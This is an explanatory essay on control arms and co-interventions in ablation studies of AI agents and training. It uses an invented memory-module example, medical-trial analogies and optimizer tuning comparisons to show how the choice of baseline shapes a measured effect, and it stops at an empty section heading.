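# Baselines and control conditions in ablation studies of AI training and scaffolding

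## Ablation studies, baselines and control arms

An ablation study estimates what one part of a system contributes by comparing the whole system with a version that lacks that part. AI researchers use ablation studies to find out which parts of a training recipe or software design are worth keeping. The result is a difference between two measurements, so it depends as much on the version without the part as on the complete system.

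Suppose a team builds an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and reading their output. The agent has a memory module that saves notes during the task and later shows the relevant ones to the model. The agent solves 63% of a set of programming tasks with the module and 55% without it, and the team reports that memory adds 8 percentage points.

The 55% agent, which lacks the memory module, still has the same language model, which may have been trained on similar tasks. It also has the text of its recent steps, which is already a kind of memory, because a language model reads the conversation so far, up to some limit. If the agent can write files, it can keep notes there. All of this can shrink the measured effect of the module. Other factors can inflate it. The instructions may still direct the agent to consult the missing memory, so that it wastes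 steps on failed calls. Or the module may have called the language model a few extra times per task to write its summaries, and the 55% agent got nothing in exchange for those calls. A reader can't tell from the difference in scores which of these factors contributed to it.

### The working vocabulary

Each condition in an experiment is an arm. The treatment is the thing whose effect the experiment is meant to measure, here the memory module. The arm without it is the control arm, which AI papers usually call the baseline. They use "baseline" loosely, for an older method, the unmodified model, or a score reported in a previous paper.

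The memory module is part of the agent's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent. Nearly every scaffold includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. A scaffold does not change the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model turns input into output. Only training changes them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

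At each step in generating text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. In training, the seed also determines things like the order of the training examples. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore shows how much a score varies by chance in both training and testing.

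Random variation can be large relative to the effects that ablations report. If scores of 63% and 55% each come from 100 tasks, and the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 8-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 tasks per run, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 55% to 63% is 8 percentage points, or about 15% relative to the starting value. Relative figures make a treatment's gains look larger when the baseline is low. For example, an improvement from 2% to 4% is 2 percentage points, but 100% in relative terms.

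"Baseline" also has a meaning in reinforcement learning that is unrelated to control arms. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family behind most reinforcement learning of language models, weight each attempt by R − b, where R is the attempt's reward and b, the "baseline", is a reference value such as the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. If b is 0.6, a correct attempt with reward 1 gets a weight of +0.4 and a failed one with reward 0 gets −0.6. As long as b does not depend on the attempt it applies to, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can make the update much less noisy. Both meanings can appear in the same paper, for example when an ablation removes b and the result is compared with a baseline in the control-arm sense.

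### From brain surgery to software

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away", and physiologists used it for the surgical removal of tissue. In *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System*, which appeared in English in 1831, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens described cutting away parts of animals' brains and recording which abilities the animals lost. One hen lived for six months without her cerebral lobes. She stood, walked when he pushed her and grew very fat, but she did not see, hear or look for food. Flourens kept her alive by opening her beak and feeding her. When he stopped for three days and heaped corn around her, she ate nothing, and he had no doubt that she would have starved.

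Two pigeons with the same injury did starve, in a room full of food. What a bird can do without its cerebral lobes therefore has more than one answer, and the answer depends on what the experimenter keeps supplying. Flourens also had a comparison that many later ablations lack. He put two more pigeons in that room after removing a different structure, one that birds need for sight, and these birds found the food. Brain surgery alone could not explain the starvation, then. His translator was unconvinced all the same, and suspected that the shock of such severe wounds, and not the missing tissue, caused the gradual loss of faculties that he saw as he cut deeper. (Surgical trials now deal with that worry by giving the control group a sham operation, a form of placebo control.)

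Later work on monkeys revealed a different difficulty. In *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, Wurtz (2015) recounts that removing part of the primary visual cortex blinded monkeys in part of the visual field, but they could see there again within a month or two, although the tissue had not grown back. Damage to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, caused no lasting loss of detection by itself. Damage to both left the monkeys blind wherever the two affected parts of the visual field overlapped. An experimenter who removed only the colliculus would have inferred that it contributes nothing to detecting a light. Wurtz concludes that behaviour after an ablation reflects both the loss and the compensation by other areas. The same can happen with an agent that has both a memory module and a file for notes, because removing either one might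 barely reduce its performance even if removing both would reduce it greatly.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, printed in 1975. Engineers had designed every component of these systems, but nobody could tell from the overall score how much each one contributed. Removing a component would show its contribution only if the system degraded gracefully, meaning that it kept working, but less well, without that component.

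### Removing a part or replacing it

In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe described ablation and substitution as two ways to evaluate a complex AI system. Their example of ablation was removing a cache, which stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to repeat work. They argued that it is easy to predict that caching has some effect, so researchers should find out whether removing it hurts all types of problem equally and, if not, why. A program can run without a cache, but many AI systems were so brittle that they collapsed when a component was removed. A collapse shows that the rest of the program needed something in that place, but very little about whether the component was any good. For such systems, Cohen and Howe suggested replacing the smart component with a "dumb" one, such as an exhaustive search through every option in place of a sophisticated strategy for choosing what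 to try next.

Researchers still use removal and replacement, and now also addition. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for the automated planning of ablations, includes a survey in which people drafted ablation plans for papers new to them. For each entry, participants had to choose whether to remove, replace or add, and list any replacements or additions worth testing.

A substitute is itself a strategy, so the result of the ablation depends on which substitute the researchers choose. If they replace a smart component with exhaustive search, the component looks worthless on small problems, where the search finds every answer, and indispensable on large ones, where it never finishes. The team with the memory module has a similar choice among at least three substitutes, each of which would produce its own figure in place of the 55%, and none of which is equivalent to having no memory. An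 empty store would keep the extra tool and the instructions about it. A verbatim copy of the last ten steps would test whether choosing what to remember beats simple recency. Notes from some other task would keep the added text but remove its relevance.

To learn what one component of a trained neural network does, researchers switch it off and watch how the network's output changes. Switching it off means replacing its activation, the set of numbers it outputs, with a baseline value, and the obvious choice is zero. But zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a preprint on the internal circuits of language models, points out. The later parts of the network learned to work with the values the component normally sends. If those values are usually around 5, zero is an unusual input that may have a large effect on those later parts.

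The preprint lists several alternatives. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation inserts the value the component takes on a deliberately altered input. Optimal ablation inserts a constant chosen to keep the model's error as low as possible. Another method corrupts the input with random noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros for its main experiments, then repeats them with means to check whether the findings depend on the choice. This seems to be good practice, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to ablations of a network's internal components.

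### Co-interventions

*Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (Langley, 1988) called machine learning fortunate among the empirical sciences because its researchers can control so many factors, much as physicists and chemists do. Machine learning researchers can rerun an agent with one line of code changed, which is impossible with an animal. But this control helps only with factors that someone has thought to hold constant. For the rest, the most useful vocabulary comes from medicine.

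Herbert, Kasza and Bø (2018), in *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*, define the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so a trial compares groups, and the control group may get usual care, no treatment or a placebo. A co-intervention is anything else participants receive during the trial that can change the outcome. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, the groups should differ only in the intervention being evaluated, and the protocol should list which other relevant care it allows or prohibits. According to the EQUATOR Network's *24b. Concomitant Care*, part of its guidance on reporting trials, researchers should report the number and percentage of participants in each arm who received such care.

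*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that compared fenofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, with a placebo. During the trial, 17% of the placebo group took statins, another class of drug that protects the heart, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group. The placebo group's greater use of statins may have hidden some of fenofibrate's benefit. Such an imbalance sometimes has little effect. In a trial of hormone therapy, 22% of the placebo group and 18% of the treated group used statins, and adjusting for the difference moved the hazard ratio for heart disease only from 0.99 to 0.96.

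Bührer and colleagues also examined 164 cardiovascular trials from leading journals and found that about three quarters did not report co-interventions adequately. The trials with inadequate reporting showed somewhat larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). This gives readers a reason to want co-interventions listed, but it cannot show that hidden co-interventions produced the larger benefits, because it is a correlation with poor reporting and the interval nearly reaches 1.

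### Ablating a scaffold and ablating training

Which co-interventions to look for in AI depends largely on whether the treatment works around the weights or on them.

Researchers can ablate part of a scaffold without changing the model's weights. For example, they switch off the memory module and rerun the agent on the same tasks. This takes comparatively little compute, so they can run many tasks and several seeds. Typical co-interventions either change along with the module or stand in for it: the wording and length of the prompt, the number of model calls and tokens, the attempts and time allowed, other tools that do a similar job, and the code that picks the final answer out of the agent's output.

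A stage of training is harder to remove, because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates left. Researchers have to go back to the model as it was before that stage and train it again without the ingredient they are testing. The second run can cost as much as the first, so researchers are tempted to use only one seed per arm, a smaller model, or the model before training as the only control. Typical co-interventions are the effort spent on tuning settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of updates, the amount of data, the choice of which saved version of the model to report, and practice with the format of the test. For example, a model fine-tuned on worked maths solutions may get better at maths, but it also learns to put its answer where the grading program reads it, which the model before fine-tuning never practised. If the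 starting model had already been trained on many worked solutions, the control arm has received some of the treatment, which is contamination.

Retraining also reintroduces the compensation that Wurtz describes in monkeys, because a network trained from the start without a component can learn to do that component's job elsewhere. Retraining without a part therefore estimates how good the system could have been without it, while deleting the part from a finished network estimates how much that network depends on it. These estimates can differ widely. Agents can combine both problems. If the team trained its model with the memory module switched on, the model may have learned to rely on the module to store information, and part of the drop to 55% would then come from that reliance. An agent trained without the module from the beginning might score higher than 55%, which would shrink the 8-point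 difference.

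## What a true null control would be

An effect is a difference between two scores, and each score belongs to a complete set of conditions. Suppose the two agents that scored 63% with the memory module and 55% without it could both also keep notes in a file. To separate the effects of the module and the file, write Y(t,c) for the score with treatment t and co-intervention c. Here t is 1 if the agent has the module and 0 if it doesn't, and c is 1 if the agent has a notes file and 0 if it doesn't. The team then runs all four versions on so many tasks that chance hardly matters, with these invented results:

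| Score (% of tasks solved) | No notes file (c = 0) | Notes file (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory module (t = 0) | 40 | 55 |
| Memory module (t = 1) | 60 | 63 |

The same module adds 20 points when neither agent has a file and 8 points when both do. If only the treated agent has the file, the team compares 63 with 40 and reports 23 points. If only the control agent has it, the team compares 60 with 55 and reports 5.

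Statisticians call such scores potential outcomes. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022) sets out the same four for studies where a second factor reaches participants in an unknown way, as most co-interventions do.

To see where the 23 and the 5 come from, write c1 for the co-intervention in the treated arm and c0 for the co-intervention in the control arm. The team measures Y(1,c1) − Y(0,c0). Subtracting and adding Y(0,c1), the score of an agent that lacks the module but has the treated arm's co-intervention, gives:

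Y(1,c1) − Y(0,c0) = [Y(1,c1) − Y(0,c1)] + [Y(0,c1) − Y(0,c0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the treatment with the co-intervention held at c1. The second is the effect of the unequal co-intervention, which is zero when c1 equals c0. The 23 points are therefore 8 for the module plus 15 for the file, and the 5 points are 20 for the module minus 15 for the file.

Subtracting and adding Y(1,c0) instead splits the same 23 points into 20 for the module and 3 for the file. Both splits are correct, so the module's share of the total has no single value.

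Imbalances are often partial. Notes files might turn up in 17% of the control runs and 8% of the treated runs, the same rates as statin use in the fenofibrate trial that Bührer and colleagues describe. The control arm would then average 42.6% and the treated arm 60.2%. The measured effect would be 17.7 points, compared with 20 if no run had a file.

### When a shared co-intervention cancels

It is tempting to think that anything both arms receive drops out of the comparison. This holds only if effects add. If the notes file were worth 15 points with or without the module, the agent with both would score 40 + 20 + 15 = 75%, and the module would be worth 20 points in either column. In the table that agent scores 63%, which is 12 points short. The shortfall is the interaction:

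Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 63 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −12

The interaction is negative because the file and the module do similar jobs. It would be positive for two parts that need each other, such as a search tool and a module that stores search results. Giving both arms the same co-intervention removes the second bracket and makes the comparison fair, but the first bracket still depends on which co-intervention the arms share.

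*When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* (Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues, 2023) covers the medical version. Patients on a drug and patients on a placebo both benefit from believing in the treatment and from the natural course of the illness. If these benefits are equal in the two arms, they cancel. They still cancel if belief speeds up natural healing equally in both arms, because that is an interaction between two things the arms share. But only one arm gets the drug, so if the drug works better or worse in patients who are already recovering, the difference between the arms changes, just as the module's effect changes when both agents get a file.

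Whether effects add also depends on the scale. *Treatment effect* (2026), a critique of how statisticians define such effects, points to an assumption in R. A. Fisher's early work on experiments that a treatment shifts every unit's outcome by the same amount. In one of its examples, the treatment multiplies a rate, so the effect is a constant shift only on a logarithmic scale. Success rates can behave similarly. Suppose the module eliminated a third of an agent's failures, whatever else the agent had. Failures would fall from 60% to 40% without the file and from 45% to 30% with it, so the module would add 20 points to the success rate without the file and 15 with it. In the invented table, failures with the file fall only to 37%, not 30%, so the module and the file overlap on this scale too.

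One could average the module's effect over the co-intervention. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines the effect of one factor at each fixed level of the other, and general effects as weighted averages of these. With equal weights, the module's average effect is (20 + 8)/2 = 14 points. If 80% of the agents in use have a notes file, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 10.4 points. Both averages can be useful, but readers need to know the weights, and no agent in the table gains 14 points from the module.

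### Removing one part and adding one part

A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full system and removes each part in turn. An add-one-in ablation starts from the bare system and adds each part alone. When effects don't add, these designs give different answers:

| | Memory module | Notes file | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the full agent | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Added to the bare agent | 20 | 15 | 35 |

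The two parts together raise the score by 23 points, from 40% to 63%. The parts' individual effects add up to less than half of that gain when measured by leave-one-out, and to more than the full gain when measured by add-one-in.

Many papers use a third design, a stacked table that adds the parts one at a time. The steps always sum to the total gain, but the credit each part gets depends on the order. The module gets 20 points and the file 3 if the module is added first, but the module gets 8 and the file 15 if the file is added first. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI research assistants, includes a task in which the AI must summarise a stacked table. The baseline scores 61.2, module A brings it to 66.2, module B to 67.2 and module C to 67.7. The intended takeaway is that A provides the largest gain, while B and C add smaller improvements on top of A. The qualifier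 "on top of A" is needed because the table covers only four of the eight possible combinations, and none of them has B or C without A. If the modules overlap, B might have gained most of A's 5 points had it been added first.

*Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games. One of the six, distributional learning, predicts the spread of future rewards and not only their average. In one of two test conditions, DQN had a median score of 79%, where 100% is human performance. Adding distributional learning alone raised the score to 164%, and the full agent scored 223%. But the full agent's performance fell most when either of two other components was removed: prioritised replay (learning more often from surprising experiences) or multi-step learning (looking several rewards ahead). *Rainbow* correctly describes its removal results as contributions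 "in the context of this specific combination".

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, ran both designs on nine small games and control problems, with 10 or 100 runs for each. Adding distributional learning to DQN sometimes made it worse, as in Acrobot and Freeway. Removing it from the full agent sometimes made that agent better, but the paper's examples are MountainCar and Seaquest. Used alone, each design would probably have raised doubts about distributional learning in a different set of games.

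Researchers can find interactions directly with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains why one-at-a-time tests are not enough. If two components help only in combination, adding either one alone shows no benefit, and removing either one from the full set loses the whole benefit, so each appears responsible for all of it. However, a factorial experiment requires 16 versions of the agent for four components and 1,024 for ten. It also can't separate the effects of components that share code. Two of the four components in that paper call the same program to check files, so the estimated effect of one includes some of the work that the other does.

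The preprint *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On average over ten seeds, adding instructions to reason in a structured way lowered the score by 0.018 when the agent had only tools, and raised it by 0.027 when the agent had tools and reflection. The change of sign could be chance, because the scores of the agents involved vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. In the first sweep, which used a single seed, the two changes were −0.067 and +0.059, and most of that apparent interaction disappeared with more seeds.

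The same preprint has evidence that interactions matter less than the invented table might suggest. Liu fitted a formula that gives each component one fixed value regardless of the others. It explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores and predicted held-out scores better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. If this were typical, one number per component would be nearly enough. However, the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variance, so the good fit is weak evidence that the effects of the other four components add up.

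### Whether a language model has a null

A null control, in the strict sense, receives nothing that could change the outcome. All the control agents so far received a great deal that could, and there is a good argument that no language model can be a null control.

Every run has a prompt, and even an empty one is a choice that usually produces text unrelated to the task. Every run also has a length limit and a decoding rule for turning the model's probabilities into text, such as sampling or always taking the likeliest token. The weights reflect all of the model's training. Without training, they are random numbers and the output is gibberish. An agent built on random weights would fail every task with or without a memory module, so the module's measured effect would be zero, which nobody would consider its true effect.

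In practice, the arms that researchers label as bare still give the agent a good deal of structure and information. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), a study of whether scientific method helps an AI agent, the agent in the "no scaffold" arm still proposes solutions, tests them and gets a score. In the "floor prompt" arm, the agent still gets the problem statement and its last attempt.

A control arm can also lack something agents need to complete the task. Liu's tool component included the protocol for submitting a final answer, so removing the tools removed that protocol too. Agents without tools had F1 scores of 0.000 to 0.099, compared with 0.142 to 0.284 for agents with tools. As Liu acknowledges, part of the apparent benefit of tools comes from being able to submit an answer.

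Something else may also do the removed part's work. *PublicAgent* (2025) removed one specialist at a time from a team of agents that analyse public data, and the orchestrator, which coordinates the agents, did the missing specialist's work. Across five models, the version without the analysis specialist lost 76% to 100% of its comparisons with the full system. This is good evidence that the specialist does the analysis better than the orchestrator. The paper's claim that the design "isolates each agent's contribution" is too strong, because no arm left out the analysis step.

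A sceptic could argue that ablation effects are meaningless because an effect needs a zero point, and if none exists, the number only reflects the experimenter's choice of control. In the invented table, a team that wants its module to look impressive can report an effect of 23 points, while a rival can report 5 for the same module.

The argument goes too far, because a measurement can depend on a chosen baseline and still be correct. Mountains have heights even though somebody had to choose the sea level from which maps measure them. Another laboratory can test the claim that "the module adds 8 points to this model, with this prompt, this decoding rule and a notes file", and could find it false. A laboratory that measures a gain of 20 points without the file has not contradicted that claim. The differences of 5 and 23 points are also correct, but each is between systems that differ in two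 ways, so it is a mistake to credit them to the module.

A more serious version of the objection is that the 8 points are meaningful but might not apply to anyone else's agent, which will have a different prompt and different tools. How well the number generalizes depends on how large the interactions are, which researchers have to measure in each case. The finding that the module helps is more general than the finding that it helps by 20 points, because the module helps both with and without the file but the size of the gain changes.

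A usable null control is therefore defined relative to a stated set of co-interventions. Both arms receive these co-interventions, and the control arm receives nothing in place of the treatment. By this definition, the 40% agent and the 55% agent are both null controls, but for different questions, and which one to use depends on what the reader wants to decide.

Medical researchers similarly distinguish between explanatory and pragmatic trials. Herbert and colleagues illustrate the difference with an operation for children who keep getting middle-ear infections. Children in the control group might get more paracetamol and more ice cream. An explanatory researcher would object to this, because they want to measure the operation's effect against a rigidly defined control. A pragmatic researcher can accept it, because parents who decline the operation would comfort their child anyway. Similarly,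 an agent may write more notes to its file once its memory module is removed. For a developer deciding whether to ship the module, those extra notes are part of the alternative to shipping it.

### The waiting list

Some psychotherapy trials use a waiting list as the control, which looks much like a null because patients on it get no therapy from the trial until the comparison is over. Other trials use usual care, which is whatever treatment patients would ordinarily receive.

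Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, compared waiting-list and usual-care controls across 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. They measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Therapy had an effect of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.04) against waiting lists and 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) against usual care. Only three trials included both controls, so this is mostly a comparison between different trials. The trials also differed in other ways, such as how they recruited patients, but the gap remained after adjustment for those differences.

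The gap seems to come mainly from the control arms. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 from start to finish and patients in usual care by 0.64, while patients in therapy improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial (1.52 and 1.44). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the difference between the control arms was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. The pattern is also less clear in the share of patients whose symptoms at least halved. That share was 16% on waiting lists and 19% in usual care, compared with 42% and 36% in the matching therapy arms. The difference between the therapy arms was not significant in a simple comparison.

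Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, ran 4,281 meta-analyses on 415 trials and found the same pattern. The average effect was 0.66 when the control was a waiting list and 0.52 when it was usual care. Both studies draw on the same database of trials, so this is not independent confirmation.

Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waiting lists make therapy look better than it is, but the gap alone doesn't show this. If usual care helps patients, therapy should add less to usual care than to no treatment, so both figures could be right, like the 8 and the 20 in the invented table. Showing that waiting lists inflate the effect would require evidence that being on one is worse than getting no treatment at all.

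Nikolakopoulou and colleagues provide some. They re-analysed 123 trials with 12,596 participants and estimated how much cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied form of psychotherapy, raises the odds that a patient's symptoms halve:

| Control condition | Odds ratio for the same therapy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | 4.59 (3.51 to 5.99) |
| No treatment | 2.46 (1.81 to 3.33) |
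| Psychological placebo | 2.23 (1.41 to 3.52) |
| Pill placebo | 1.70 (0.99 to 2.93) |

On these estimates, the odds of recovering this far on a waiting list are 0.54 times the odds with no treatment. One explanation, which Cuijpers and colleagues also favour, is that people who expect therapy soon put off trying to change. If so, the waiting list would be a mildly harmful treatment used as a null control. But no trial in the analysis compared a waiting list with no treatment directly, so the 0.54 comes from chains of other comparisons. The calculation also assumes that effects add and that expectations are equal across arms. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues themselves doubt the second assumption, because patients in psychotherapy trials usually know which treatment they are getting.

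A different problem in drug trials is that readers often can't tell what the control group received. Of the 164 cardiovascular trials that Bührer and colleagues examined, 89 gave no information about co-interventions. The 8% larger benefit in poorly reported trials changed little when they adjusted for blinding, funding or trial design. But the decomposition gives no reason to expect larger benefits from poor reporting alone, because the second bracket can be positive or negative. The pattern better fits a possibility that Bührer and colleagues allow for, that poorly reported trials tend to be weaker in general. They could not test whether unbalanced co-interventions affected the results, because most of the trials had not published figures on them.

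### Rerunning the same model

A laboratory can copy a model's weights and run the copies on the same tasks in all four cells of the table, so every arm tests the same model. A patient who has taken a placebo and a statin for five years, by contrast, can't go back to the start and take the placebo alone.

*YouRA* (2026), which describes an AI system for carrying out research projects, uses matched comparisons. It ran three models on ten tasks with the full system, and again after removing each of four components, which gives 30 matched pairs per component. Because a hard task lowers both scores in a pair, it doesn't distort the difference between them. All four removals lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but 30 pairs were too few to rank the components. When the drops were compared with each other, every adjusted p-value was 1.000.

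Part of the waiting-list problem also doesn't apply to language models, because a model in the control arm doesn't act as if help is coming later unless its prompt promises it. The closest equivalent is an instruction to consult a module that has been removed, and the team can delete that instruction.

Even when two copies of a model have identical weights, a team can give one a longer prompt or more attempts, and that difference can affect the comparison. Results also vary randomly between runs, even with identical weights, so each cell still needs many runs.

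Copying a model also can't remove contamination from its original training, because every copy shares it. The laboratory can measure what more maths training adds to a model that has already had some, but to measure the effect on a model that has had none, it would have to train a new one from scratch.

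## Baselines that were tuned less or run with faults

When researchers train a model from scratch, their effort to find good settings is a co-intervention that isn't visible in the finished model. A team that proposes a new training method usually runs it many times and keeps the best version, while the baseline often gets its settings from an older paper. Part of the difference in scores then comes from the extra tuning, which would have helped the baseline too.

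### Why the same settings are not a fair match

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose for a training run and that training itself doesn't change. They include the learning rate, the batch size (how much data goes into each update), the weight decay (how strongly each update shrinks the weights towards zero) and the warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate climbs to its peak). Researchers can't calculate the best values in advance, so they try several and keep the ones that give the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

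Giving both arms the same hyperparameters can favour one of them, even though the arms then differ only in the method, because the same value can affect two methods differently. An optimizer, for example, is the algorithm that turns each batch of data into a change in the weights. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, works best at about 0.1. Running both at either value favours the optimizer that works best there.

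To separate the method from its settings, write L(m,h) for the loss of method m with hyperparameters h, and L\*(m) for the lowest loss that m can reach with any hyperparameters. The regret r(m,h) = L(m,h) − L\*(m) is what m loses by using h. If an old and a new method share the same h, then:

L(old,h) − L(new,h) = [L\*(old) − L\*(new)] + [r(old,h) − r(new,h)]

The left bracket compares the methods at their best. The right bracket only reflects which of them h happens to suit.

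Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured both. Xin tested a change to Muon, an optimizer that handles a layer's weights as a matrix rather than one by one. Muon normally keeps its weight-decay coefficient constant, and the new version lowers it as the learning rate falls. From the same starting coefficient, the new version applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run. The starting coefficient Xin used for both versions was too high for such small models, by a factor of about five for constant decay and about four for the new version, so it hurt both but hurt the baseline more.

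At that shared setting, the new version's loss was 0.0350 bits per byte lower than the old version's. After Xin tuned both versions, the difference was 0.0026 (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034, four pairs of runs). Tuning therefore removed 0.0324 bits per byte, or 93%, of the apparent gain. The compute saving fell from a factor of 1.52 to 1.03.

Xin repeated the comparison on larger models, with a simpler search that kept the learning rate fixed:

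| Parameters used per token | Gap at shared settings | Gap after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

Xin concludes that the advantage is small but real, and that it grows with size. I put much less weight on the growth. Some of the rise in the last column comes from the shrinking gap at shared settings. If that gap had stayed at 0.0350, the share would have reached only 15%. The two larger sizes also had only one run per setting, and some of the best values lay outside the range that Xin searched. This is a single-author preprint on tiny models, so its 93% is an example of how bad the distortion can get rather than an estimate of its usual size.

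### Eleven optimizers, each tuned

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about AdamW and ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Papers had claimed that newer optimizers speed up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The team trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on one, two, four or eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

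For six combinations of model size and data, the researchers tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, held the rest at their current best values, and accepted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. In one example, a 300-million-parameter model trained with AdamW reached a loss of 3.298 with its starting hyperparameters. Doubling the warm-up lowered the loss to 3.282, and then halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Muon's tuned loss at the same size and data was 3.224, a lead of about 0.04. The lead would have been about 0.07 if AdamW had kept its starting values, even though these already included the best learning rate on the grid.

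For six more combinations, they searched again only over the hyperparameters whose best values shift with model size or data, which were four for AdamW and one for Muon. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best values from the 12 smaller combinations and extrapolated. To check the extrapolation, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size with the smallest amount of data. The extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

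Speed-up here means how many times as many tokens AdamW needs to reach the same loss as another optimizer. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the other optimizer needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. No optimizer exceeded 1.4. The best ones work on whole matrices, as Muon does, and their speed-up was 1.4 at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 at 300 million and 520 million, and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion.

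### Tuning, size and timing

Three things separate the claimed factor of 2 from the measured 1.1, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

Tuning probably explains most of the drop in speedup from 2 to 1.4, because the drop appears even on small models. Many of the papers that claimed a factor of 2 took their AdamW baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues retrained a 100-million-parameter model with that recipe and changed only the learning rate. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as those papers had claimed for their new methods. The drop was smaller for Soap, one of the few optimizers whose inventors tuned the baseline separately. They claimed a speedup of 1.4, and Wen and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.3 on mid-sized models.

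Model size explains the drop from 1.4 to 1.1, since Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW at every size. But the figure for the largest model is sensitive to small tuning errors. With the most data, AdamW ended at a loss of 2.752 and Muon at 2.748. The last doubling of AdamW's data lowered its loss by 0.035, so Muon's lead of 0.004 is equivalent to roughly a tenth more data. An error of 0.003 in loss from either optimizer's settings, the same size as the error in the extrapolation check, would remove most of that lead or nearly double it.

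Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The difference is about 0.002 by their published formulas, but the curves differ from the measured losses by 0.003 and 0.005 on average, so the predicted difference is too small to detect.

When two methods are compared can change which one ranks higher. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross during this decay, so an optimizer that leads halfway may finish behind. Wen and colleagues suspect that this made Muon look better in one comparison by the team behind the Kimi models, which stopped both arms before the learning rate had fully decayed. They do not estimate how much timing added to the published speed-ups.

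The decline with size may not apply to every optimizer of this type. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a variant that fixes the size of each weight matrix gained 20% to 30%, and its gain grew during training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both of those runs by hand, so that result has the weakness the original study set out to remove.

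Earlier work had already identified these problems. Xin credits Choi and colleagues with showing in 2019 that rankings of optimizers change when researchers tune every hyperparameter, including those they usually leave alone. Schmidt and colleagues compared the optimizers of the time in 2021 and, by Wen and colleagues' account, found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups. In 2023 the AlgoPerf benchmark included tuning budgets in its rules. Most of the claims of a twofold speed-up came after this work. One of those claims was for Sophia, an optimizer that Hall, Ma and Liang had helped to invent. They were also three of the four researchers who later found that it gave little speed-up.

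### Faults in the software

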